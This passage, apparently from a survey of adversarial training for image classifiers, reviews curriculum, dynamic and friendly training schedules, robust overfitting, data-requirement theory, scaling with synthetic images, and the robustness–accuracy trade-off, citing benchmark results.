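No term can be negative, because no pixel has moved by more than ε. So c is zero only if every pixel either has a zero gradient or has moved by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For the two-input classifier with PGD steps of 0.04, c starts at 0.201 and falls to 0.135, 0.050 and then 0, when PGD reaches the worst corner of the box. In the one-pixel example, FGSM's full step raises c from 0.4 to 0.8, a clear sign that it has overshot. However, c can be zero at a local maximum with a lower loss than the worst case, or anywhere the gradient vanishes. On a network with masked gradients, a failed attack could therefore look complete.

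To check the measure, Wang and colleagues made PGD examples against a small CIFAR-10 network and sorted them into 20 groups by their value of c. Groups with lower c had higher loss, and the network classified them less accurately. They also compared networks trained with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks were trained on examples with c closest to zero, although the average loss hardly differed between the networks.

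In standard training, PGD examples had much lower values of c at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the network was trained on the most thoroughly optimised examples when it had learned least. Wang and colleagues then trained a network with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest, and it was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They suggest that very hard examples early on may keep a network from learning useful features, but they did not test this explanation directly.

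### Tightening the target every epoch

Dynamic adversarial training turns the measure into a stopping rule. At epoch t, the target is

c_t = max(0, c_max × (1 − t/T′)).

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100, so the target falls by 0.005 per epoch and reaches zero 20 epochs before the end of training. For each image, PGD stops as soon as c is no higher than the target, or after ten steps. In the last 20 epochs, PGD stops early only if it has fully converged.

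The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is reversed. As printed, it would continue the attack only on images that had already met the target. The paper's text and the comment beside that line both give the rule described here.

The rule applies to each image separately, so it controls difficulty more precisely than a fixed number of steps does. Wang and colleagues found that, in the curriculum method, examples made with the same number of steps varied widely in c, so a single lesson contained both weak and strong examples.

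### Stopping soon after the first mistake

Curriculum and dynamic training both need someone to decide in advance how difficulty should rise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, tried to make the classifier's own mistakes set the pace. Their method, friendly adversarial training, uses early-stopped PGD:

1. The program checks the classifier's prediction before each PGD step.
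2. If the prediction is still correct, PGD takes another step, up to a maximum of K.
3. Once the prediction is wrong, PGD takes τ more steps, if the maximum allows, and stops.

With τ = 0, the classifier trains on the first altered image it misclassifies. If it already misclassifies the original, it trains on the original. With τ = K, the method is the same as standard training.

The two-input classifier shows why the number of steps rises. With steps of 0.03, PGD first causes a mistake at (0.41, 0.29), after three steps. The loss there is 0.718, below the 0.744 at the corner that ordinary PGD would reach. One update on this milder example, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (2, −3) to about (2.210, −2.851). The classifier now classifies even the worst corner correctly, so the next search finds no mistake and runs for the maximum number of steps.

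Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend in real networks. The average number of steps rose gradually during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they lowered the learning rate. Early stopping also saves computation, since many searches end before reaching the maximum number of steps.

Friendly training changes the objective as well as the schedule. Among the permitted changes to an input that cause a confident mistake, it uses the one with the lowest loss, whereas standard adversarial training looks for the highest loss. As long as PGD can still cause mistakes, the training loss therefore no longer estimates the worst-case loss. Where PGD finds no mistake, friendly training still uses the strongest example it can find.

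Zhang and colleagues avoid the worst examples because PGD can push an image far into the region of another class. They trained a small network to tell birds from deer and plotted the signals in one of its later layers. Examples from 20-step PGD mixed the two classes heavily, while examples from early-stopped PGD left them mostly separate. Heavily mixed classes are harder to fit, which may be why strong attacks reduce clean accuracy.

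The choice of τ supports this view. On two networks, raising τ from 0 to 10 steadily lowered clean accuracy, but robust accuracy levelled off once τ reached about 2. Zhang and colleagues started their main CIFAR-10 experiment with τ = 0 and raised it by one at epoch 50 and again at epoch 90, so the schedule was only partly automatic.

### What happened when others tested the curriculum

Wang and colleagues compared the curriculum and dynamic methods with standard training on a WideResNet, the type of network that Mądry and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues later copied these results and added their own, so the table contains only one retest of the curriculum. The Carlini–Wagner attack here is PGD with a different loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. All tests used a budget of about 8.

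| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% | 56.10% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% | 57.17% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% | 63.53% |
| Friendly, training budget 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% | 65.52% |
| Friendly, training budget 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% | 65.94% |

The curriculum's 23-point lead had disappeared. Curriculum training was 0.3 points ahead of standard training under PGD-20 but 4.5 points behind under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and its clean accuracy was almost 10 points lower. In the original paper, the full method reached 90.36% clean accuracy on DenseNet-161, about 5 points below ordinary training.

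Wang and colleagues do not say whether their retest used rounding or batch mixing. They describe the curriculum only as a gradual increase in the number of PGD steps, and say that they set the other parameters as in the original papers. Their 42.28% is close to the 41.40% that Cai and colleagues reported for the curriculum alone without rounding, but the networks and attacks were different, so it is unclear from the two papers why the results differ so much.

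The higher figure still appears in the literature. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) lists 69.27% in its table of results without mentioning the rounding or the retest. It also gives the attack as seven-step PGD, although the figure came from a much wider set of attacks.

### Robustness or clean accuracy

The dynamic method raised accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it lowered accuracy on clean (unaltered) images by 2.3 points. On a much smaller network, it beat standard training on all three measures. Clean accuracy rose from 66.31% to 72.17%, accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40%, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 36.33% to 37.26%. The curriculum had about the same clean accuracy on that network, 72.40%, but did not clearly improve robustness.

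Friendly training at the standard budget raised clean accuracy by 2 points. Its 0.3-point lead under PGD-20 is smaller than the 0.4-point standard deviation across its five runs. Doubling the training budget improved robustness by 4.1 points under PGD-20 and 1.9 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the comparison doesn't include standard training at the doubled budget, so it cannot show how much of this gain came from early stopping.

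The baseline is also a problem, because the figures for standard training match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, while the others came from later training runs. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that basic settings differed widely between papers and could matter more than the methods being compared. For example, a slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training keeps the weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, more than twice the dynamic method's gain under PGD-20.

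### What AutoAttack found

Pang and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the earlier papers lacked. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without friendly early stopping and kept all other settings the same. The table shows the runs in which they raised τ at epochs 40 and 100.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
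| ResNet-18 | Friendly | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WideResNet | Friendly | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |

They also tried two other timings for raising τ. Every time, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.0 points and accuracy against AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.8 points, while accuracy against PGD-10 fell by no more than 1.1 points. Friendly training therefore traded robustness for clean accuracy, and a test with PGD alone would have missed most of the lost robustness. Bai and colleagues had concluded that methods of this kind improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness. For friendly training, these results support only the improvement in clean accuracy.

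In the version of the RobustBench leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published, the comparison looks more favourable to friendly training, which scores 53.51% against AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. The leaderboard does not list which variant of friendly training this is, but it is probably not the standard-budget version, because its clean accuracy is 84.52%, well below that version's 89.34%.

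Zhang and colleagues also combined early stopping with TRADES, a method that trains on original images and penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its altered version. TRADES alone scores 53.08% on the leaderboard, only 0.4 points behind the friendly network. Pang and colleagues raised the TRADES score to 54.28% by changing only the weight decay. The friendly network's large lead over the 2017 method is therefore weak evidence for early stopping.

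Sitawarin and colleagues independently developed another method that stops the attack early, and their network scores 50.72%. The published leaderboard has no entry for curriculum or dynamic adversarial training, so the main evidence for those two methods is their results against PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Raising the budget

A schedule can also raise the perturbation budget while keeping the number of steps fixed. In 2019, Qin and colleagues increased the budget from 0 to 8 over the first 15 epochs. Pang and colleagues tested the same kind of increase over 10, 15 and 20 epochs on both of their networks. At this budget, the gradual increase made almost no difference. Accuracy against AutoAttack was lower in all six runs, by at most 0.5 points, and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points.

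A gradual start may matter more when the final attack is harder. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of starting with weak examples shrank as they lowered the training budget towards 2. With such a small box, the loss surface is simpler and the worst example is easier to find, so early and late attacks differ less.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets, from about 8 to 38, and tested every network with a budget of 8. Under standard training, robust accuracy rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the training budget exceeded about 15. Friendly training did much better at large budgets when the test attack was PGD, but both methods did poorly against the Carlini–Wagner attack above a training budget of about 19. They suggest that a network trained on many PGD examples becomes specialised in resisting them, and that an attack with a different loss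 searches in different directions.

Other methods give each image its own budget. *MMA training* (2020) adjusts the budget to the image's distance from the boundary between classes. Bai and colleagues list its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 47.18% under 100-step PGD, but it scores 41.44% against AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studies a similar method, instance-adaptive training, which starts using separate budgets after five epochs of standard training. The method reduced robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on new images late in training.

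### Giving difficult images more weight

A program can also change how much each image counts in the weight update, without changing the attack. MART, a method from 2020, penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for original and altered images, as TRADES does. It multiplies each image's penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of the original image. This factor is four times as large for an image with p = 0.2 as for one with p = 0.8.

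Zhang and colleagues tested the released MART and TRADES networks, which had the same design, under almost identical settings. MART had higher accuracy under PGD-20 (58.24% to 57.18%) but lower accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack (53.67% to 54.72%).

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), from 2021, gives more weight to images that PGD can make the model misclassify in fewer steps. On the RobustBench leaderboard, GAIRAT scores 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method by Carmon and colleagues with the same network design. Both used extra training data.

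Self-adaptive training instead gives less weight to images the network is unsure about. It gradually replaces each image's label with a target based on the network's own predictions, and weights the image by how confident that target is. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* finds that this also reduces robust overfitting. On the leaderboard, self-adaptive training scores 53.34%, 0.3 points above TRADES, whose loss it adapts. In these comparisons, neither giving difficult images more weight nor giving them less has produced a large gain against AutoAttack.

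### Letting the attack adapt to each image

A second network can choose the attack. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) describes LAS-AT, a 2022 method in which the second network produces a different attack for each image as training proceeds. Like the generator in a GAN, this network can retain what it learned in earlier rounds. SORA, the 2026 method for one-step training, adapts without a second network, using two gradients to estimate how far each step should go.

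## Why robustness on training images fails to carry over to new ones

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD. The network classified almost all of the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of the failures occurred only under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack reached about 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

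Changing the attack schedule does not add any photographs. However the program alters them, CIFAR-10's training images all come from the same 50,000 originals.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images even after they fit the training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8, and tracked its accuracy against a ten-step attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

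Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on altered training images kept falling. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a researcher who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table shows results under the maximum norm, with a budget of 4 for ImageNet and 8 for the other datasets.

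| Dataset | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released. Its accuracy varied by about 9 points between the last few epochs, so how far it fell is uncertain. Under the Euclidean norm, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell less, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

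Robust overfitting is a separate problem from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. A multi-step attack on the training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting appears only on new images, even under the attack used in training. FGSM training can show robust overfitting without collapsing. In one such run on CIFAR-10, accuracy against PGD fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

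### What the learning-rate drop does

Because the decline on CIFAR-10 began soon after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. These smoothed the accuracy curves, but the network still overfitted, and its best accuracy was always lower than with the sudden drop. Changing the size of the drop helped a little. Lowering the rate to 0.006 after epoch 100 gave a best accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 53.3% for the usual 0.01 and 50.7% for 0.05.

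Overfitting can also begin without a sudden drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before any such drop. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

Wider networks did not remove the problem either. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a residual network and found a large gap between the best robust accuracy during training and the final robust accuracy at every width. The best accuracy still rose with width, so a wider network helped as long as training stopped in time.

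### Early stopping against newer methods

Early stopping means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy instead of the last epoch. This changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a large improvement over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code for a full training schedule, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and against the same 20-step attack.

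"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains from newer training methods. Its evidence comes from PGD attacks, though, and later results with friendly adversarial training show that two methods can have similar accuracy under PGD but differ by more than two points under AutoAttack.

Choosing the epoch with the highest test accuracy also gives an unfair advantage, because the test images then influence which network is chosen. To measure this advantage, they set aside 1,000 training images and chose the epoch with those instead. The ResNet-18 chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 points below the epoch with the highest test accuracy.

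Standard remedies for overfitting did worse than stopping early. With the best setting of each, a ResNet-18 that trained to the end reached:

- 44.8% with a penalty on the squares of the weights;
- 47.0% with a penalty on their absolute values;
- 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels;
- 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out a square of each image.

Stronger versions of these remedies reduced overfitting further but also kept the network from learning enough. Early stopping can only recover the best network produced during the run. Getting a better one requires more data or a different way of updating the weights.

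### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the cause in the amount of training data. They studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly, with two classes labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of *d* numbers:

x = yθ + noise

Here y is the label and θ is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know. The pattern has Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each entry is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). The noise in each entry can be much larger than the pattern, but a classifier can combine many entries.

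The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a list of weights w, and classifies a new input by the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A single training example is enough for an error of at most 1% on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can change every entry of an input by ε can lower the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Noise that remains in the weights after averaging increases this sum and so helps the attacker.

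Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. The table gives approximate values of the score for the correct class.

| Training examples | Average score | Standard deviation | Most an attack can subtract | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | About half |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,380 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

Even with one training example, the average score is almost four standard deviations above zero, so errors on unaltered inputs are very rare. The attack reduces that average to zero. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, and the attack is then too weak to change most predictions.

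The gap widens for larger inputs. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for robust learning, if ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. If the input has a hundred times as many entries, robust learning needs about ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs one example.

They also proved that no other method can do much better. If the noise is at its maximum permitted level and the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, any learning method gets nearly half of the inputs wrong under attack. In the proof, the attacker has the same training examples as the learner and uses them to form the best estimate of θ. The attacker then subtracts this estimate from every new input in class +1 and adds it to every new input in class −1. Given only the training data, the shifted inputs from both classes have the same distribution.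 With few examples, the best estimate is close to zero, so the shift fits within the attacker's budget.

### When the extra examples are unnecessary

Whether robust learning needs more data depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every input value is either 1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than chance. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. A linear classifier needs many more to be robust, but one example is enough for a classifier that first replaces every positive value with 1 and every negative value with −1, because this thresholding restores the original input exactly for any budget below 1.

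The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images a network needed to become robust, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. This may explain why robustness carries over to new images much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. SVHN has more than 600,000 images, enough to show that accuracy on unaltered images levels off well before accuracy under attack as the training set grows.

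These results fit the theory, but the theory can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. Its constants are unknown, and it assumes that images follow bell curves centered on two patterns, which photographs don't.

### Unlabelled photographs

If robust training lacks images rather than labels, unlabelled images should help. In the example with 10,000 entries, the classifier built from one labelled example is almost always right on unaltered inputs. It could label three more examples, and averaging all four would give the robust classifier.

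An ordinary classifier can label a large collection of unlabelled photographs, which adversarial training then uses alongside the labelled ones. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 such images to CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Adding these images was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping.

However, accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next and averaged only 52.9% over the last five, so most of the benefit depended on choosing a good epoch.

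### Synthetic images from diffusion models

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can supply as many new images as the classifier can use. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a large network trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs scores 57.14% against AutoAttack. A 2021 network of the same design that also trained on diffusion images scores 64.20%. The later network also used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, so the synthetic images may not account for the whole difference.

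It's surprising that synthetic images help, because the diffusion model that generates them learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every use of the training examples, including training a generator on them first, so synthetic images can't get around a limit of that kind. If they raise robust accuracy, ordinary adversarial training must have been leaving some of the information in the photographs unused. Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore due to the training method rather than a shortage of photographs.

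### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Two other remedies leave the images alone and change how training handles the weights. In 2020, Wu, Xia and Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation, which applies the idea of a worst case to the weights as well as the image:

1. PGD alters the training images as usual.
2. The program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss on those images.
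3. It computes the gradient at the moved weights.
4. It returns to the original weights and applies the update there.

Suppose two sets of weights both have a training loss of 0.10, but a small change to the weights raises the first loss to 0.50 and the second only to 0.15. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, but training with perturbed weights favours the second, where the loss is flatter. Flatter solutions often do better on new data, although researchers still debate why. The method needs one extra forward and backward pass per update, which adds about 9% to the computation for training with ten-step PGD.

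On RobustBench, TRADES scores 53.08% without weight perturbation and 56.17% with it, using the same network design. Changing only the weight decay can also raise the TRADES score, so the perturbation may explain only part of the 3-point gain.

Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones, takes even less compute. Updates that push the weights back and forth cancel out in the average, while consistent changes remain.

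In Pan's experiment on catastrophic overfitting, the network with averaged weights stayed robust while the robustness of the network with the current weights collapsed. Averaging could help much less against the slower decline in PGD training.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on scale. They trained residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of a generator, with FIDs from 35.54 (the lowest quality) to 1.65 (the highest). All the runs used TRADES, ten-step PGD and weight averaging, so the study does not isolate the effect of averaging.

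They then fitted a formula to the test loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The estimated E was 0.56 for one of the better generators, which had an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a perfect generator. The formula also predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic images that were left out of the fit, although it fitted poorly when the lowest-quality set was included.

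According to the formula, the numbers of weights and images should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, the best choice is about 9 times as many weights and 11 times as many images. The previous leading network, from 2023, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, with the same total computation, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

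Their best network scored 73.71% against AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It trained on 500 million examples, with seven synthetic images, drawn from a pool of 300 million, for every CIFAR-10 photograph. Another network trained only on synthetic images and still reached 71.7%.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates to several hundred million times more computation than they tested. It also assumes the same general training method and type of network. A better method could reach a given accuracy with far less computation, and might change the ceiling.

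### Altered images that also mislead people

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some altered images no longer matched their labels. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the altered versions of these images to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid.

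In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. An altered horse, for example, could look like a different animal. The other 61% showed no clear object. Some of the original images were also hard to classify, but average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions.

If people correctly labeled every image the network got right, their average accuracy over the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raises this estimate to 96.46% and the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

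The close match between the two figures near 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. One is extrapolated far beyond the data, and the other comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study. The human figure also depends on which network the attack targeted, because attacks on robust networks tend to make changes that are meaningful to people. The study does make a strong case that a budget of 8 can change what some 32-pixel images show. On those images, agreeing with the original label is a poor test of robustness.

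### The best scores in 2026

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in June 2026. In the same paper, the leading network on CIFAR-100 scored 42.7% with a budget of 8, and the leading network on ImageNet scored 58.3% with a budget of 4. Both scores come from the paper's shortened version of AutoAttack, run on part of the test images.

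The paper also describes a new last layer for the network that raised the CIFAR-10 leader's score on the shortened test from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The layer compares an image's internal features with a typical set of features for each class. Some of those typical features come from the other images in the same batch, and a small change to an image can make them change abruptly. These abrupt changes can mask gradients, so the test included attacks on substitute versions of the network. The result is promising, but the score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard, and a better adaptive attack could lower it.

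### Fitting noise and the law of robustness

Theoretical work from 2026 offers several explanations of why robustness is hard to learn. One line of research starts from noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness concerns models that fit such labels more closely than the true pattern would allow. For a broad class of data, such a model can be smooth, meaning that its output changes slowly as its input changes, only if it has at least on the order of *n* × *d* weights, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of values in each.

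More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected this law to the gap between training and test data. They measure error by squared loss and assume that the labels contain unavoidable noise with variance σ². Let R be the average training error on unaltered inputs, ρ the largest change an attacker may make under the Euclidean norm, and L the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. An attack can then move the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The test error can never be below σ². Therefore

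gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If the labels contain no noise, the right-hand side is never positive, so the inequality gives no information. It is therefore of little use on CIFAR-10, where most labels are clear.

More and colleagues also proved that one known form of the law, in which L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), stays the same when the law is linked to robust generalisation. This bound hardly constrains an image classifier. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and doubling the number of images would raise it by only 0.02%. If the analysis covers only models with a small error, the bound on L also depends on the attacker's budget and on how small that error is. These results are about smooth functions in general, so they do not show which functions PGD training finds.

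In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) studied how much an attack increases the ability of a family of models to fit random labels. Earlier bounds on this increase grew with the width and depth of the network, which suggested that large networks should generalise worse under attack. Chu's bound does not depend on width, depth or the range of the inputs, and in experiments the increase did not grow much with any of them. This fits better with Rice and colleagues' finding that wider networks reach higher robust accuracy.

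### When overfitting does no harm

A model can fit its training data completely, noise included, and still do well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in adversarial training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each patch gets. The proof covers a much simpler model than a real vision transformer, with a single attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

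The data are simplified too. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise unrelated to it. The theorem also requires far more values per patch than training examples, a strong enough signal compared with the noise, and an attack that always finds the worst case. Under these conditions, the training loss under attack approaches zero and the robust test error is at most

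exp(−K(1 − τ/μ)²).

Here τ is the attacker's budget for each patch, μ is the size of the signal, and K grows with the number of values per patch and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With K = 20, the upper bound on the error is tiny without an attack, about 0.7% if the budget is half the size of the signal, and 82% if it is nine-tenths.

The attack budget also affects what the model learns. With a small budget, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. At moderate budgets, the attack cancels this learning, and the model gives every patch almost equal weight. The model can still generalise, but needs a stronger signal or more examples.

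Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on artificial data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agreed with the theory about when overfitting is harmless. The theorem applies only if the signal is larger than anything the attacker can remove, so it does not contradict Rice and colleagues' results. In photographs, some features that identify a class may be weak enough for the attacker to remove.

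### The size of the region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence. They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in.

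One of their measures, the participation ratio, equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 because most of the variation lies in one direction.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real photographs of one class, though another method gave about 20. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change should be enough to move a picture of a dog into the region for cats.

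Salvatore and colleagues quantified this for a simplified region, a stretched sphere centred at a random point. As the region's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50. The average squared distance between two random images is 512. An attacker with a budget of 8 still can't cover a squared distance of 50, because even the corners of the permitted box are at a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified region therefore shows the direction of the effect but doesn't account for its size.

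Among 18 networks with different levels of robustness, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to have higher robust accuracy, and their regions tended to lie further from images. Even the most robust networks had regions of much higher dimension than the photographs.

Part of this relationship may come from how the regions were sampled. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A small change to the noise is enough to make an easily misled network confident, so the samples keep nearly all of that variation. A high measured dimension could then be a result of the network's weakness rather than its cause. The explanation based on dimension also does not account for the gap in robustness between training and test images, because it describes one region per class and does not distinguish images the network trained on from new ones.

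## Effects on ordinary accuracy and on disturbances outside the training budget

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, by about 8 percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Researchers disagree about whether more data and better methods could remove all of this loss. A robust network may also fail on disturbances it wasn't trained on, such as larger perturbations, perturbations bounded in another norm, or fog.

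### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input contains two kinds of feature:

- one reliable feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise;
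- *d* weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

Suppose *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than guessing. But for an input labelled +1, the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature alone gives only 95% accuracy, so ordinary training learns to rely on the weak ones.

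An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features now look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that averages them is right about 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No combination of the two kinds of feature avoids the conflict. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of ordinary inputs. The reliable feature is misleading in 5% of ordinary inputs, so the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong and must follow the weak features in the rest. Under attack, most inputs have a correct reliable feature and reversed weak ones. These are indistinguishable from ordinary inputs with a misleading reliable feature, so the classifier follows the weak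 features just as often and gets at most a fifth of them right. This limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, a clean error rate of δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%.

More data can't help here, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, without any adversarial examples. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that Ilyas and colleagues gave a related explanation for the trade-off, which is that classifiers use features that predict the label but that small changes can disrupt.

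### Cases where both can be high

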